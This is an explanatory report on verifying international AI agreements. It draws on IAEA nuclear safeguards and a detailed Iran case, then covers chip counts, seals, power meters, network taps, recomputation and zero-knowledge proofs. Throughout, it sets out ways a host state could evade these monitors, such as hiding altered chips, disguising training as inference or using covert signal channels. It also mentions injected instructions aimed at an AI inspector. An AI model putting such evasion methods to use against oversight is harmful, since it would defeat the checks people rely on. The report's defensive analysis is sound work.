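In return, the protocol gives host states a right to managed access, which means they can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, plant security or information that would help others build a bomb. These arrangements must still let the agency give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. The state and the agency have to work out in each case whether a measure such as covering a machine still lets inspectors see enough.

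The agency uses this power sparingly. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the agency made 140 such visits between July 2021 and June 2022, along with 2,262 inspections and 676 checks of plant designs. The protocol is voluntary, and many states have not adopted it.

Baker finds no known attempt by any state to divert a significant quantity of safeguarded material at declared sites. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that went undetected under the older system. The Additional Protocol has no known failures so far, but it has had few tests, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while applying it. The IAEA is also slow to reach firm conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states where both kinds of agreement were in force.

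### Iran, from daily access to one power plant

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021 under the nuclear deal, but never ratified it. In the second period, inspectors sampled three places that Iran had not declared and found particles of processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later cut back access in response. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The workshop at Karaj was sabotaged that June, and Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called this absurd. The Jerusalem Post reports that by November, the agency's exclusion from Karaj was seriously affecting its ability to restore continuity of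 knowledge. Counting the centrifuges at the declared plants would not have closed this gap, because inspectors no longer knew how many Iran had made.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. The agency canceled a visit to a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that had been planned for the day the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to bring about the attack and passing information to Israel. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA replied that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement.

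The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared sites. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. On November 20 the IAEA's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. Visits to undamaged sites continued until February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time.

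In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the two sides had signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead. Since the February attacks, however, inspectors have made visits in early June and mid-September only to the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. In November, Iran told the agency that it could not even discuss resuming inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported that on November 29 the nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes. Rahman's *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026) adds that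 Eslami called the suspension a wartime security measure and said that Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors as before the war.

The most urgent worry is the uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. That would contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA should check such material every month, but it has now missed about 17 checks in a row and cannot say where the uranium is. It also doesn't know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant, even though Iran has declared it.

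In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran said it had no solid guarantee that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks." Iran has a real reason to keep inspectors away from whatever survived, because the United States bombed the sites in question, sits on the board that receives the agency's reports, and is offering up to $20 million for information about the program. But this only partly explains Iran's conduct, since it was already restricting inspectors more than four years before the first bombs fell. A state that wanted to move its uranium unseen would also give the same explanation.

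In Iran, threats and actual attacks have so far led to inspectors losing most of the access they had left. This counts against the hope of Hendrycks and colleagues that the threat of sabotage could open AI projects to inspection. A threat might work better before anyone has carried it out, but a government that expects attacks on its data centers may be reluctant to let foreign inspectors map their cooling systems.

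### What carries over to AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying this history to AI. Nearly every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear plants are, and hosts have let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting the chips in large data centers would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. Baker therefore thinks AI inspections could be made no harder than inspections that states have already accepted, but only after much preparation. Researchers would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing the owner's data. Governments would also need to start with a modest system that they could strengthen later, as the IAEA did when it began with research reactors.

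Several of the IAEA's methods would work on computer hardware with little change. A state could submit the plans of a data center before building it, and inspectors could check the power lines and network connections while the walls were still open. Inspectors could seal chips that are in storage or switched off. They could also borrow the "mailbox" declaration, in which a nuclear plant reports certain deliveries as they arrive and holds them for a set time in case an inspector comes to check. A data center could likewise log its jobs as they start and keep the records for a set time. The IAEA's burden of proof would also transfer. The agency can go to the UN Security Council when it cannot verify a state's declaration, even if it has not caught the state building a bomb.

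The timeliness goal has a counterpart in AI. Suppose the "significant quantity" were a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2024. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, that run would take about 290 days on 1,000 chips, 29 days on 10,000 chips, and three days on 100,000 chips. Inspectors could visit a 1,000-chip site once or twice a year and a 10,000-chip site every few weeks, but a 100,000-chip site would need either resident inspectors or reliable records.

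But this scheme only determines when inspectors come, and it is harder to work out what they could measure once there. Uranium is rare and radioactive, it has weight, and it leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later. An inspector can weigh a can of it without learning how the plant works. A computation leaves no such residue on the chip that performed it. Baker proposes building mechanisms into chips, such as a log that shows any tampering, to provide the kind of evidence that nuclear inspectors get from radiation. Much of Baker's optimism therefore depends on equipment that engineers would have to develop and host governments would have to trust.

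An AI inspectorate's most important threshold would also be less stable than the IAEA's. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, although experts still disagree about the IAEA's figure by a factor of eight. A limit on training compute goes out of date as algorithms improve, so the inspectorate would have to keep renegotiating it.

The IAEA's compulsory safeguards apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China are exempt as recognized nuclear powers, and they accept checks on some of their civilian plants voluntarily. An AI agreement between the two would therefore have to begin with countries that are exempt from compulsory nuclear safeguards.

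## What could an inspector establish from the building, the chips and the power?

A company would find it easiest to admit inspectors who examined its machines but read no code, data or records of what the machines had been doing. Such inspectors could compare the building with its plans, count and identify the chips, seal the racks, put up cameras, watch the gates, trace the network cables and meter the electricity. They could then estimate fairly well how much the site can compute, but would learn much less about what it has computed.

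Harack and colleagues give human inspectors three tasks. Inspectors first check all the hardware in a data center. They later recheck small parts of it when the host wants to replace something or when the inspecting side requests a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a place it suspects. They also make random visits for any checks on the chips' activity that can't be done remotely.

Most of the tools for this exist or are close to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates many verification methods, and gives all those discussed below a feasibility rating of "High," which means that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technological obstacle.

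| Method | Time to design and put in place |
|---|---|
| Register of chips, with their owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Counting the chips at a site | Under 1 year |
| Joint watch over a site's gates and perimeter | Under 2 years |
| Chip identities that are hard to forge | 1–3 years |
| Sensors for the chips' power use and network traffic | 1–3 years |
| Seals, packaging and cameras that reveal tampering | 1–5 years |

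In estimating these times, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. Even the simple items could be slow to deliver. Making enough sensors for the millions of AI chips that already existed in 2024 could take many months or a couple of years.

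### The building and the chips

Inspectors comparing a data center with its plans can use the cooling system as a cross-check. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a hall whose chips draw 130 megawatts needs equipment that can remove 130 megawatts of heat. If the cooling system could handle twice that, inspectors would want to know what else the host is running or plans to run. The extra capacity would often be innocent, because operators build for chips they expect to buy later. Cooling capacity therefore sets only a loose upper limit on how much power the chips inside are drawing.

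Counting the chips gives a much tighter limit, as long as inspectors can tell one chip from another. Otherwise a host could show the same chips at two sites by trucking them between visits, or put a newer, faster chip behind an old label. Serial numbers are not enough, since a state could copy them. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, contain a secret digital key that lets them answer a challenge no other chip could answer correctly. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips would be safe from a state that had physical access to them. Harack and colleagues mention a cheaper method for inspectors who come in person, in which an inspector puts glitter glue on a chip, photographs it, and compares the pattern at the next visit. A forger would struggle to reproduce the random arrangement of the flakes.

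Checking every chip takes a long time. Suppose an inspector needs ten minutes to reach, identify and examine one chip. Ten inspectors would then need about 42 weeks to check a site with 100,000 chips. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspectors could not fully check all the world's AI chips at short intervals. After the first full check, they would have to rely on samples.

### How many chips to check

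If the host has altered a share *f* of the chips, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the probability that they find at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The term (1 − f) is the chance that a single check picks an unaltered chip, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that every check does. If the host has altered 1% of the chips, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered 0.1%, inspectors need 3,000 checks for the same chance. The size of the site hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks work about as well on a million chips as on 100,000.

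At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 working hours and 3,000 take 500. The choice between them depends on what the altered chips could do. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. One hundred chips would need almost eight years. If the agreement set its limit at 10²⁵ operations, 300 checks would be a sensible sample for a single site. But a host with ten such sites could alter 100 chips at each and link all 1,000 together. Inspectors who made 300 checks at only one site would have a 26% chance of finding an altered chip. They would have to make 300 checks at all ten sites to raise that chance to 95%.

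The formula holds only if the host cannot guess which chips the inspectors will pick. A host that sees the list an hour early can swap the worst chips out, so inspectors should draw the sample on site and go straight to the racks. They must also recognize every altered chip they examine. If they recognize only half, they need 600 checks instead of 300. If one legitimate chip in a hundred fails the check because of a damaged label or a sloppy repair, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms, and a dishonest host could blame a real alteration on the same causes.

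Inspectors can also weaken a sample by choosing chips for convenience. Servers often hold eight chips each, so to save effort, inspectors might open 38 servers and check all 304 chips inside. If the host has concentrated its 1,000 altered chips in 125 servers, the inspectors have only a 32% chance of finding one, because they made 38 independent choices rather than 304.

Inspectors who sample only from the host's register will also miss any chip that the host left off it. Financial auditors handle the same problem by checking that listed items are in the warehouse and that items in the warehouse are on the list. Inspectors could likewise pick random rack positions or rooms and check whether the equipment there appears in the register.

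### Between inspections

Chip failures make a count harder to keep up to date. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site needed replacing each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, opening a server and installing a new chip each time.

Inspectors can put seals on servers that are running, because a seal on the casing does not interfere with the computing inside. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the server, but it is no evidence about the software, which an operator can change remotely. A broken seal proves only that somebody opened the casing, and at a busy site that might happen 14 times a day for innocent reasons. A host could hide a forbidden change among the repairs, so inspectors would need to attend them or recheck the servers afterward.

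Data centers already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would want to install their own and point them at the chips. The recordings could show someone adding a chip, removing one or changing a cable. Harack and colleagues would add infrared cameras, radar, microphones and motion sensors, so that a host would have to defeat several systems at once. They argue that properly chosen sensors like these could detect tampering without picking up anything about the computation. Cameras and seals also offset some of each other's weaknesses. If a technician blocks a camera for ten minutes, inspectors know which seals to examine.

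Inspectors would watch the gate mainly to stop chips from leaving for a secret site. Scher and Thiergart think that a data center's existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. The checks would be more intrusive than at Votkinsk, though, because a chip fits in a backpack and guards would have to search people as well as trucks. A host could again use repairs as cover, by reporting working chips as broken and shipping them away. If it did this with all 5,000 of the year's replacements, it would have enough chips to perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months. Inspectors should therefore take a chip off the register only after they have seen someone destroy it or followed it to the repair shop.

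### What a chip count proves

Suppose all these checks have worked, and inspectors are confident that a site has 100,000 chips. If each chip runs at the speed assumed earlier, 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would complete 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and could finish twelve runs of that size in a year.

The 40% is an assumption about the host's engineers, who may be better than the inspectors think. At full speed the same run would take less than 12 days, and a careful inspectorate would use full speed as its upper limit. Many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so an agreement would have to define which operations it counts.

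In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took far fewer, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their models may have taken more.

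The site in the example could therefore have trained a typical 2026 Claude model in less than a month. A site with 10,000 chips could have done it in about 290 days. The chip count caps what a host could have trained, but at a large site the cap is so high that it excludes very little. The count also does not show whether the host trained anything.

A low count is more informative. A site needs about 8,000 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, so inspectors who find only 2,000 can rule out a run of that size unless the site is working with others. How many sites they can rule out this way depends on the threshold for regulation. IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. About 800 chips could complete a run of that size in a year.

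Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than any other factor to the recent growth of AI capabilities. This worries some people who had hoped to control AI through its chips. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes post-training and called it very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. If dangerous models need so few operations, clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train them. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones could have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

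Both points seem fair, but neither makes chip counts useless. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to try out new algorithms. Chip counts may therefore remain a reasonable guide to how much AI research a country can do, even as they become a poorer guide to how capable its best model is.

### Tracing the cables

Inspectors could lower the cap by looking at how the chips are connected. Chips training a model together must keep sending each other the adjustments they calculate for its weights. If their connections cannot carry this much data, they cannot easily train a large model together.

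Scher and Thiergart propose to divide a data center into "pods" of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each pod but only a slow one to everything outside. A pod could still answer questions in text, because text takes up little space. A pod that produced 100,000 word fragments per second, at four bytes each, would need a connection of only about 3 megabits per second. If inspectors allowed it 10 megabits per second, sending one complete set of adjustments for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take about 18 days, and ordinary training requires many thousands of such exchanges. A pod on its own would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

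To check this arrangement, inspectors would look at the cables and network equipment and keep cameras on them. They would not need to read any code, and the host would not need new AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think this arrangement may be one of the most effective ways to rule out a large training run if governments needed a method soon. Purely physical inspection works best here because the layout of the cables limits what the chips can be used for.

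Pods with such slow connections might not be able to handle images or video, and the host could not use them even for the large training runs that the agreement permits. Engineers are finding ways to train with less communication, for example by compressing the adjustments or exchanging them less often, so a limit that works today might fail later. The pods would also do nothing to enforce a ban on AI systems that carry out AI research, because such systems mostly produce text and code, which a pod can still send out.

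Inspectors also have to be sure they have found every connection. Harack and colleagues warn that a host would have to show that no other device in the building can send signals out, and that this gets harder as transmitters shrink. Someone could bring one in on a small drone. One tiny transmitter would not help much with training, which needs fast links among many pods at once, but it would matter more if the inspecting side wanted assurance that no data at all was leaving the building.

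### What the electricity meter adds

A power meter gives inspectors some idea of how hard the chips have been working. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. If a site with that many chips has averaged 50 megawatts over a month, they cannot all have been running at full speed throughout. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could estimate the number of operations from a reasonably accurate energy reading, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

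Metering works best when the agreement requires the host to switch its chips off. A chip without power cannot train anything, and inspectors can confirm that the power is off. Scher and Thiergart note that a host could go further and stack the chips on a table, away from the racks that power and cool them. But a shutdown would also stop all the chips' useful work, so governments would probably accept one only in an emergency or for a short time.

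Inspectors need to know which chips are running before they can interpret the power meter. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a host that secretly replaced its chips with ones three years newer could do about four times as much computing without changing the meter reading. Sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, are even harder to assess.

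A small error can also hide a lot of computing. Two percent of 130 megawatts is 2.6 megawatts, enough to run 2,000 hidden chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 145 days. Access to the company's records would reduce this problem but not remove it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip time each workload uses, and argues that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%. At a site with 100,000 chips, 6% of a year's computing is about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which may be enough to train a frontier model, by Anthropic's figures.

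The meter's most serious weakness is that training and inference both use a lot of power. Harack and colleagues report that no one can yet reliably identify workloads from detailed power data collected inside a data center, even when the operator is hiding nothing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state might disguise a training run as inference by making it 20% slower, which would be a minor drawback if it kept the model secret. More frequent readings might help inspectors but would alarm the host because, according to Harack and colleagues, someone who measures a chip's power a thousand times per second can extract data from it. Hosts would probably agree only to averages over longer periods.

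Power readings may be more useful as a check on what the host declares. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest comparing the total computing the host has declared with the total that power meters and other sensors imply. A large gap would point to an undeclared workload. But someone would first have to confirm that the declared workloads were genuine, which requires more than power readings. Researchers also have yet to work out how to predict the power a given workload should draw on a given set of chips. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around such methods until researchers make substantial progress on problems like these.

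### How many inspectors?

A site with resident observers might need four people on duty at all times: one at the gate, one watching the camera screens, and two attending repairs and making random checks. Filling four posts for all 168 hours of the week takes 672 hours of work, or about 17 people at 40 hours each. This doesn't include cover for holidays and sickness, or interpreters, cooks and other support staff. The American team at Votkinsk had 30 people in total to keep four on watch.

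The number of sites is much less certain. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts could run about 7,700 H100 chips, which could perform nearly 10²⁶ operations in a year, so it is a reasonable cutoff for a limit of that size. Seventeen observers at each of 500 sites would total 8,500, about 31 times the IAEA's roughly 275 inspectors. The estimate of 500 is probably off, because it counts data centers with few or no AI chips and misses three years of rapid construction. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would cover sites of about one megawatt, which Scher and Thiergart estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

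No government is likely to pay for resident observers at all these sites. A force the size of the IAEA's inspectorate could fill the four posts at 16 sites, which might be enough to cover the largest. Visiting inspectors could cover the other 484. If each of those sites had four visits a year, and each visit took four inspectors a week, including travel and paperwork, the visits would occupy about 170 people. Together with the residents, that makes roughly 440 inspectors, 1.6 times as many as the IAEA has. The first full check of every site would require more work. Even so, the total supports Harack and colleagues' view that a reasonable number of inspectors could do the three tasks.

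Quarterly visits would suit a limit of 10²⁶ operations better than one of 10²⁵, because inspectors have to return before altered hardware could finish a run. A site with 7,700 chips needs about a year for 10²⁶ operations but less than six weeks for 10²⁵. For the lower limit, inspectors would have to come about once a month, and visits to those 484 sites alone would take about 500 people, compared with 170 for quarterly visits.

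## What would it take to check how a model was trained?

A chip keeps no trace of a job after the job finishes, so inspectors need evidence collected while the chips were running to learn what a data center has computed. That evidence could be measurements of the electricity the chips draw, which are easier to collect, or records of the data that pass in and out of the chips, which reveal far more.

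### Reading the current

In small tests in 2026, researchers have begun to distinguish training from inference using electrical readings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes clamping a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recording 23.4 hours of current. A program learned how the current looked during permitted work (answering requests or sitting idle), without seeing any examples of training, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The program caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

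Two earlier studies used labeled examples to build programs that recognized training with 97% and 98% accuracy. But detection fell as low as 43% when the operator disguised the training in a way those examples didn't include. Kimpson's method avoids this weakness because hidden training has to resemble the permitted work to escape detection, not just differ from other training.

The test conditions were far from those of a data center. The model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and Kimpson did not test a host that adapts its disguise to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

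The method also needs an honest recording of permitted work, made on the host's own chips. In Kimpson's test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference recordings made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and the monitor raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Inspectors therefore need another way to confirm what the chip was computing during the recording, which requires the data.

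### Record, commit, recompute

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. Another computer with the same starting weights, text and code can repeat any one step and compare the result.

Yonadav Shavit built an inspection scheme on this idea in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would save occasional snapshots of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would take the logs from a random sample of chips and check them against the developer's transcript of the training run. Harack and colleagues call this scheme the main inspiration for much of their report, but did not pursue it at length because it needs chip features that do not yet exist.

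Newer designs move the recording from the chip to the network cables, so that they can work with existing chips. The fullest account is by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that openly invites criticism. It assumes that the host and the inspecting side are rival governments with the world's best hackers, and that neither trusts the other's chips. The scheme has five stages:

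1. **Record.** Devices called network taps copy everything that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside. The host keeps the copies.
2. **Commit.** The taps turn each block of data into a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the data but does not reveal them. Only the hashes go to the inspecting side. They commit the host to its records, because it cannot later substitute more innocent ones without being caught.
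3. **Choose.** The inspecting side later picks hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data.
4. **Recompute.** Computers in a sealed room at the data center check the data against the hashes, run the computation again and compare the results. They then examine what kind of work it was and which model did it.
5. **Report.** Only a verdict leaves the room. If everything is in order, this can be just a list of the hashes checked.

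The host has to commit to a record of the training run before anyone chooses a sample of it to check. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientists to check one another's training runs, draws the sample using random numbers generated only after the commitment is public. The scientist therefore cannot prepare only the parts that others will check. After the draw, the scientist can delete the rest. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar sequence for training jobs whose data and procedure are public. A secret military model would be harder to check, because the checkers could not see its data or training procedure.

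Inspectors can keep the recomputation manageable by repeating only a sample of the training steps. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes a million equal steps. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could repeat one step in about four minutes and 300 steps in 21 hours. As with altered chips, 300 checks would probably catch a host that had falsified 1% of the steps.

A larger sample could enforce a fairly low limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that had falsified 0.1% of its records. If each record represents about the same amount of computing, 0.1% of a year's work at a 100,000-chip site is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below a limit of 10²⁵ operations, which neither a chip count nor a power meter could enforce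 at a site of this size.

Cankaya argues that these odds favor the inspectors, since a host that wants to cheat in secret has to escape every check. But a government could build a replica of the system and practice in private until its attack worked reliably.

### When honest work doesn't match

Recomputation works only if repeating honest training gives the same result. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips do not always add in the same order. *SciCheck* allows for this by comparing the size of the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the training steps being checked, but any such tolerance also makes some cheating possible without detection.

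Cankaya would instead have the host log everything that affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together. The sealed room could then reproduce the result exactly. Making training exactly repeatable slows it down. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with seven billion weights on eight chips. Some ways of dividing a larger model among chips would slow training much more with current software.

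Even if the training can be repeated exactly, a mismatch could come from a lie, a software fault or a cosmic ray. As with chip repairs, a host could hide cheating among genuine faults, but an agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting side treated every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system to find its typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them, but leaves the details open.

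### Training is harder to record than inference

A few hundred chips can serve a model, and a tap on their outside connection can record the text going in and out fairly cheaply. Training may involve every chip in the building, and most of the data passes between the chips. Inspectors would have to tap the fast links inside the cluster or record only what enters and leaves the cluster as a whole. Cankaya expects that taps on the internal links could record only random samples of the traffic, and engineers are still testing whether they can split the light signals at such speeds.

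Recording traffic only at the edge is easier but proves less. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway to do this. It hashes the traffic and removes messages hidden in its timing and in unused parts of the data packets. They acknowledge that the gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret workload out, but would not directly stop the workload.

How much this helps depends on what the host has promised. A host could still try to send signals by radio, by sound or through the power lines, and Cankaya thinks it much more realistic to hold such channels below about 1,000 bits per second than to close them completely. At that rate, sending out a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years. But the same channel could carry more than 3,000 pages of text a day, enough for a forbidden research system to send out its findings.

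Inspectors could also check that a server is not storing a forbidden model. They would fill its memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at short notice. If some of the memory held anything else, the server could not return the right data in time. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. The servers could do no other work during the check, so inspectors could not run it often.

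### A room that neither side controls

The sealed room is the most sensitive part of the scheme, because the inspecting side's computers would process the host's weights and customer data there. Cankaya would put at least three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. Every set would receive the same data, and nothing could leave the room unless their answers agreed. Each government would also compare results on its own simple devices and use fast commercial chips only for the heavy calculation. The fast chips would not be given the host's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip could not simply repeat it.

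Recomputation can show which calculation took place, but not always what it was for. To judge whether a model was doing forbidden research, software would have to read and interpret the model's work. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude judged from readings of chips' power, memory and temperature whether the chips were training or running a model. An AI inspector that reads text would have a harder job, since the text could contain instructions meant to mislead it.

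Harack and colleagues would check the training in a separate data center that both sides inspect and guard, preferably in a third country. Normally nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared an attack. If software could not settle a question, a human assessor could look at agreed parts of the data and send out a yes or no answer.

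A joint center could protect the inspecting side's secrets too. For example, a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass. However, the host's most valuable data would have to leave its territory, even if encrypted, whereas in Cankaya's scheme the data never leave the monitored site. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no publicly available solution to the security problems. They call the feasibility of such a center a major crux for AI verification.

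### What zero-knowledge proofs would add

A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary. It lets the inspecting side confirm that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the weights or data. The host would produce the proof, so no foreign computer would handle its secrets, but producing one takes a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 word fragments through a model with 13 billion weights. This may already be fast enough to check samples of inference. For models of that size, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Training is much harder to prove, and an earlier estimate was that the proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre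 and colleagues think they could reduce the slowdown in training to between 2% and 10% by proving only random parts of the calculation. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. For example, they say nobody has demonstrated a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a model with even a million weights. (Other systems have proved single fine-tuning steps on larger models, but only in simplified arithmetic.) Their design does not yet cover post-training by reinforcement learning, and its most secure version needs a network tap that the inspecting side owns and installs.

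### Six layers of verification

Any of these tools might fail, so Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what each chip did | Rivals may distrust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
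| Network taps | Records of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | A check that declared work is genuine and accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie without being caught |
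| National intelligence | Information the host did not offer | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Baker and colleagues warn that hosts could, for now, get around power checks, and the same warning applies to all three technical layers. The other three layers could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. The layers may also be less independent than they look, because taps and sensors both need guards to stop the host from tampering with them and trusted computers to analyze the results. A failure in the guards or the computers could therefore undermine both.

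### What people on site would do

Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, because human inspectors learn secrets and could not check millions of workloads a day. But the design still needs people to make the machines' evidence believable.

Inspectors would first have to check that every cable leaving the servers goes through a tap. They could examine the glass parts that split the light signals under a microscope, or take a few to a laboratory. Similar checks could miss sabotage in a computer chip. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side rely only on chips made in its own country.

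After installation, someone has to watch the equipment continuously. Cankaya's list of what to monitor covers everyone who enters the data center, the devices they touch, the tap cables, the outside perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds. Cameras and sensors could do much of this, backed up by vetted guards from different backgrounds. Resident observers are well suited to this work, while visiting inspectors could test random samples of the equipment.

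Observers could also watch the steps that later evidence depends on, such as technicians making the reference recordings for a current probe, wiping a server's memory or loading the host's data into the sealed room. If the computers in the room disagreed, inspectors would have to find out whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

In all these jobs, observers support a technical check. They cannot replace a missing tap, but where the important evidence is not in the computers, they can replace technical checks, for example by asking researchers who directs their work or why they stopped a project. If governments signed an agreement tomorrow, the recording equipment would not be ready, so they would have to rely heavily on interviews and physical inspections.

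### How far along the technology is

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these tools at a workshop hosted by the research organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), states that many of the approaches were not yet ready to deploy at scale. One researcher presented a prototype for recomputing inference, but the summary lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

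Organizations that are willing to cooperate can already do some private checking. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. Such demonstrations rely on technologies like confidential computing, a set of chip features that protect data during a computation and confirm which code is running. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

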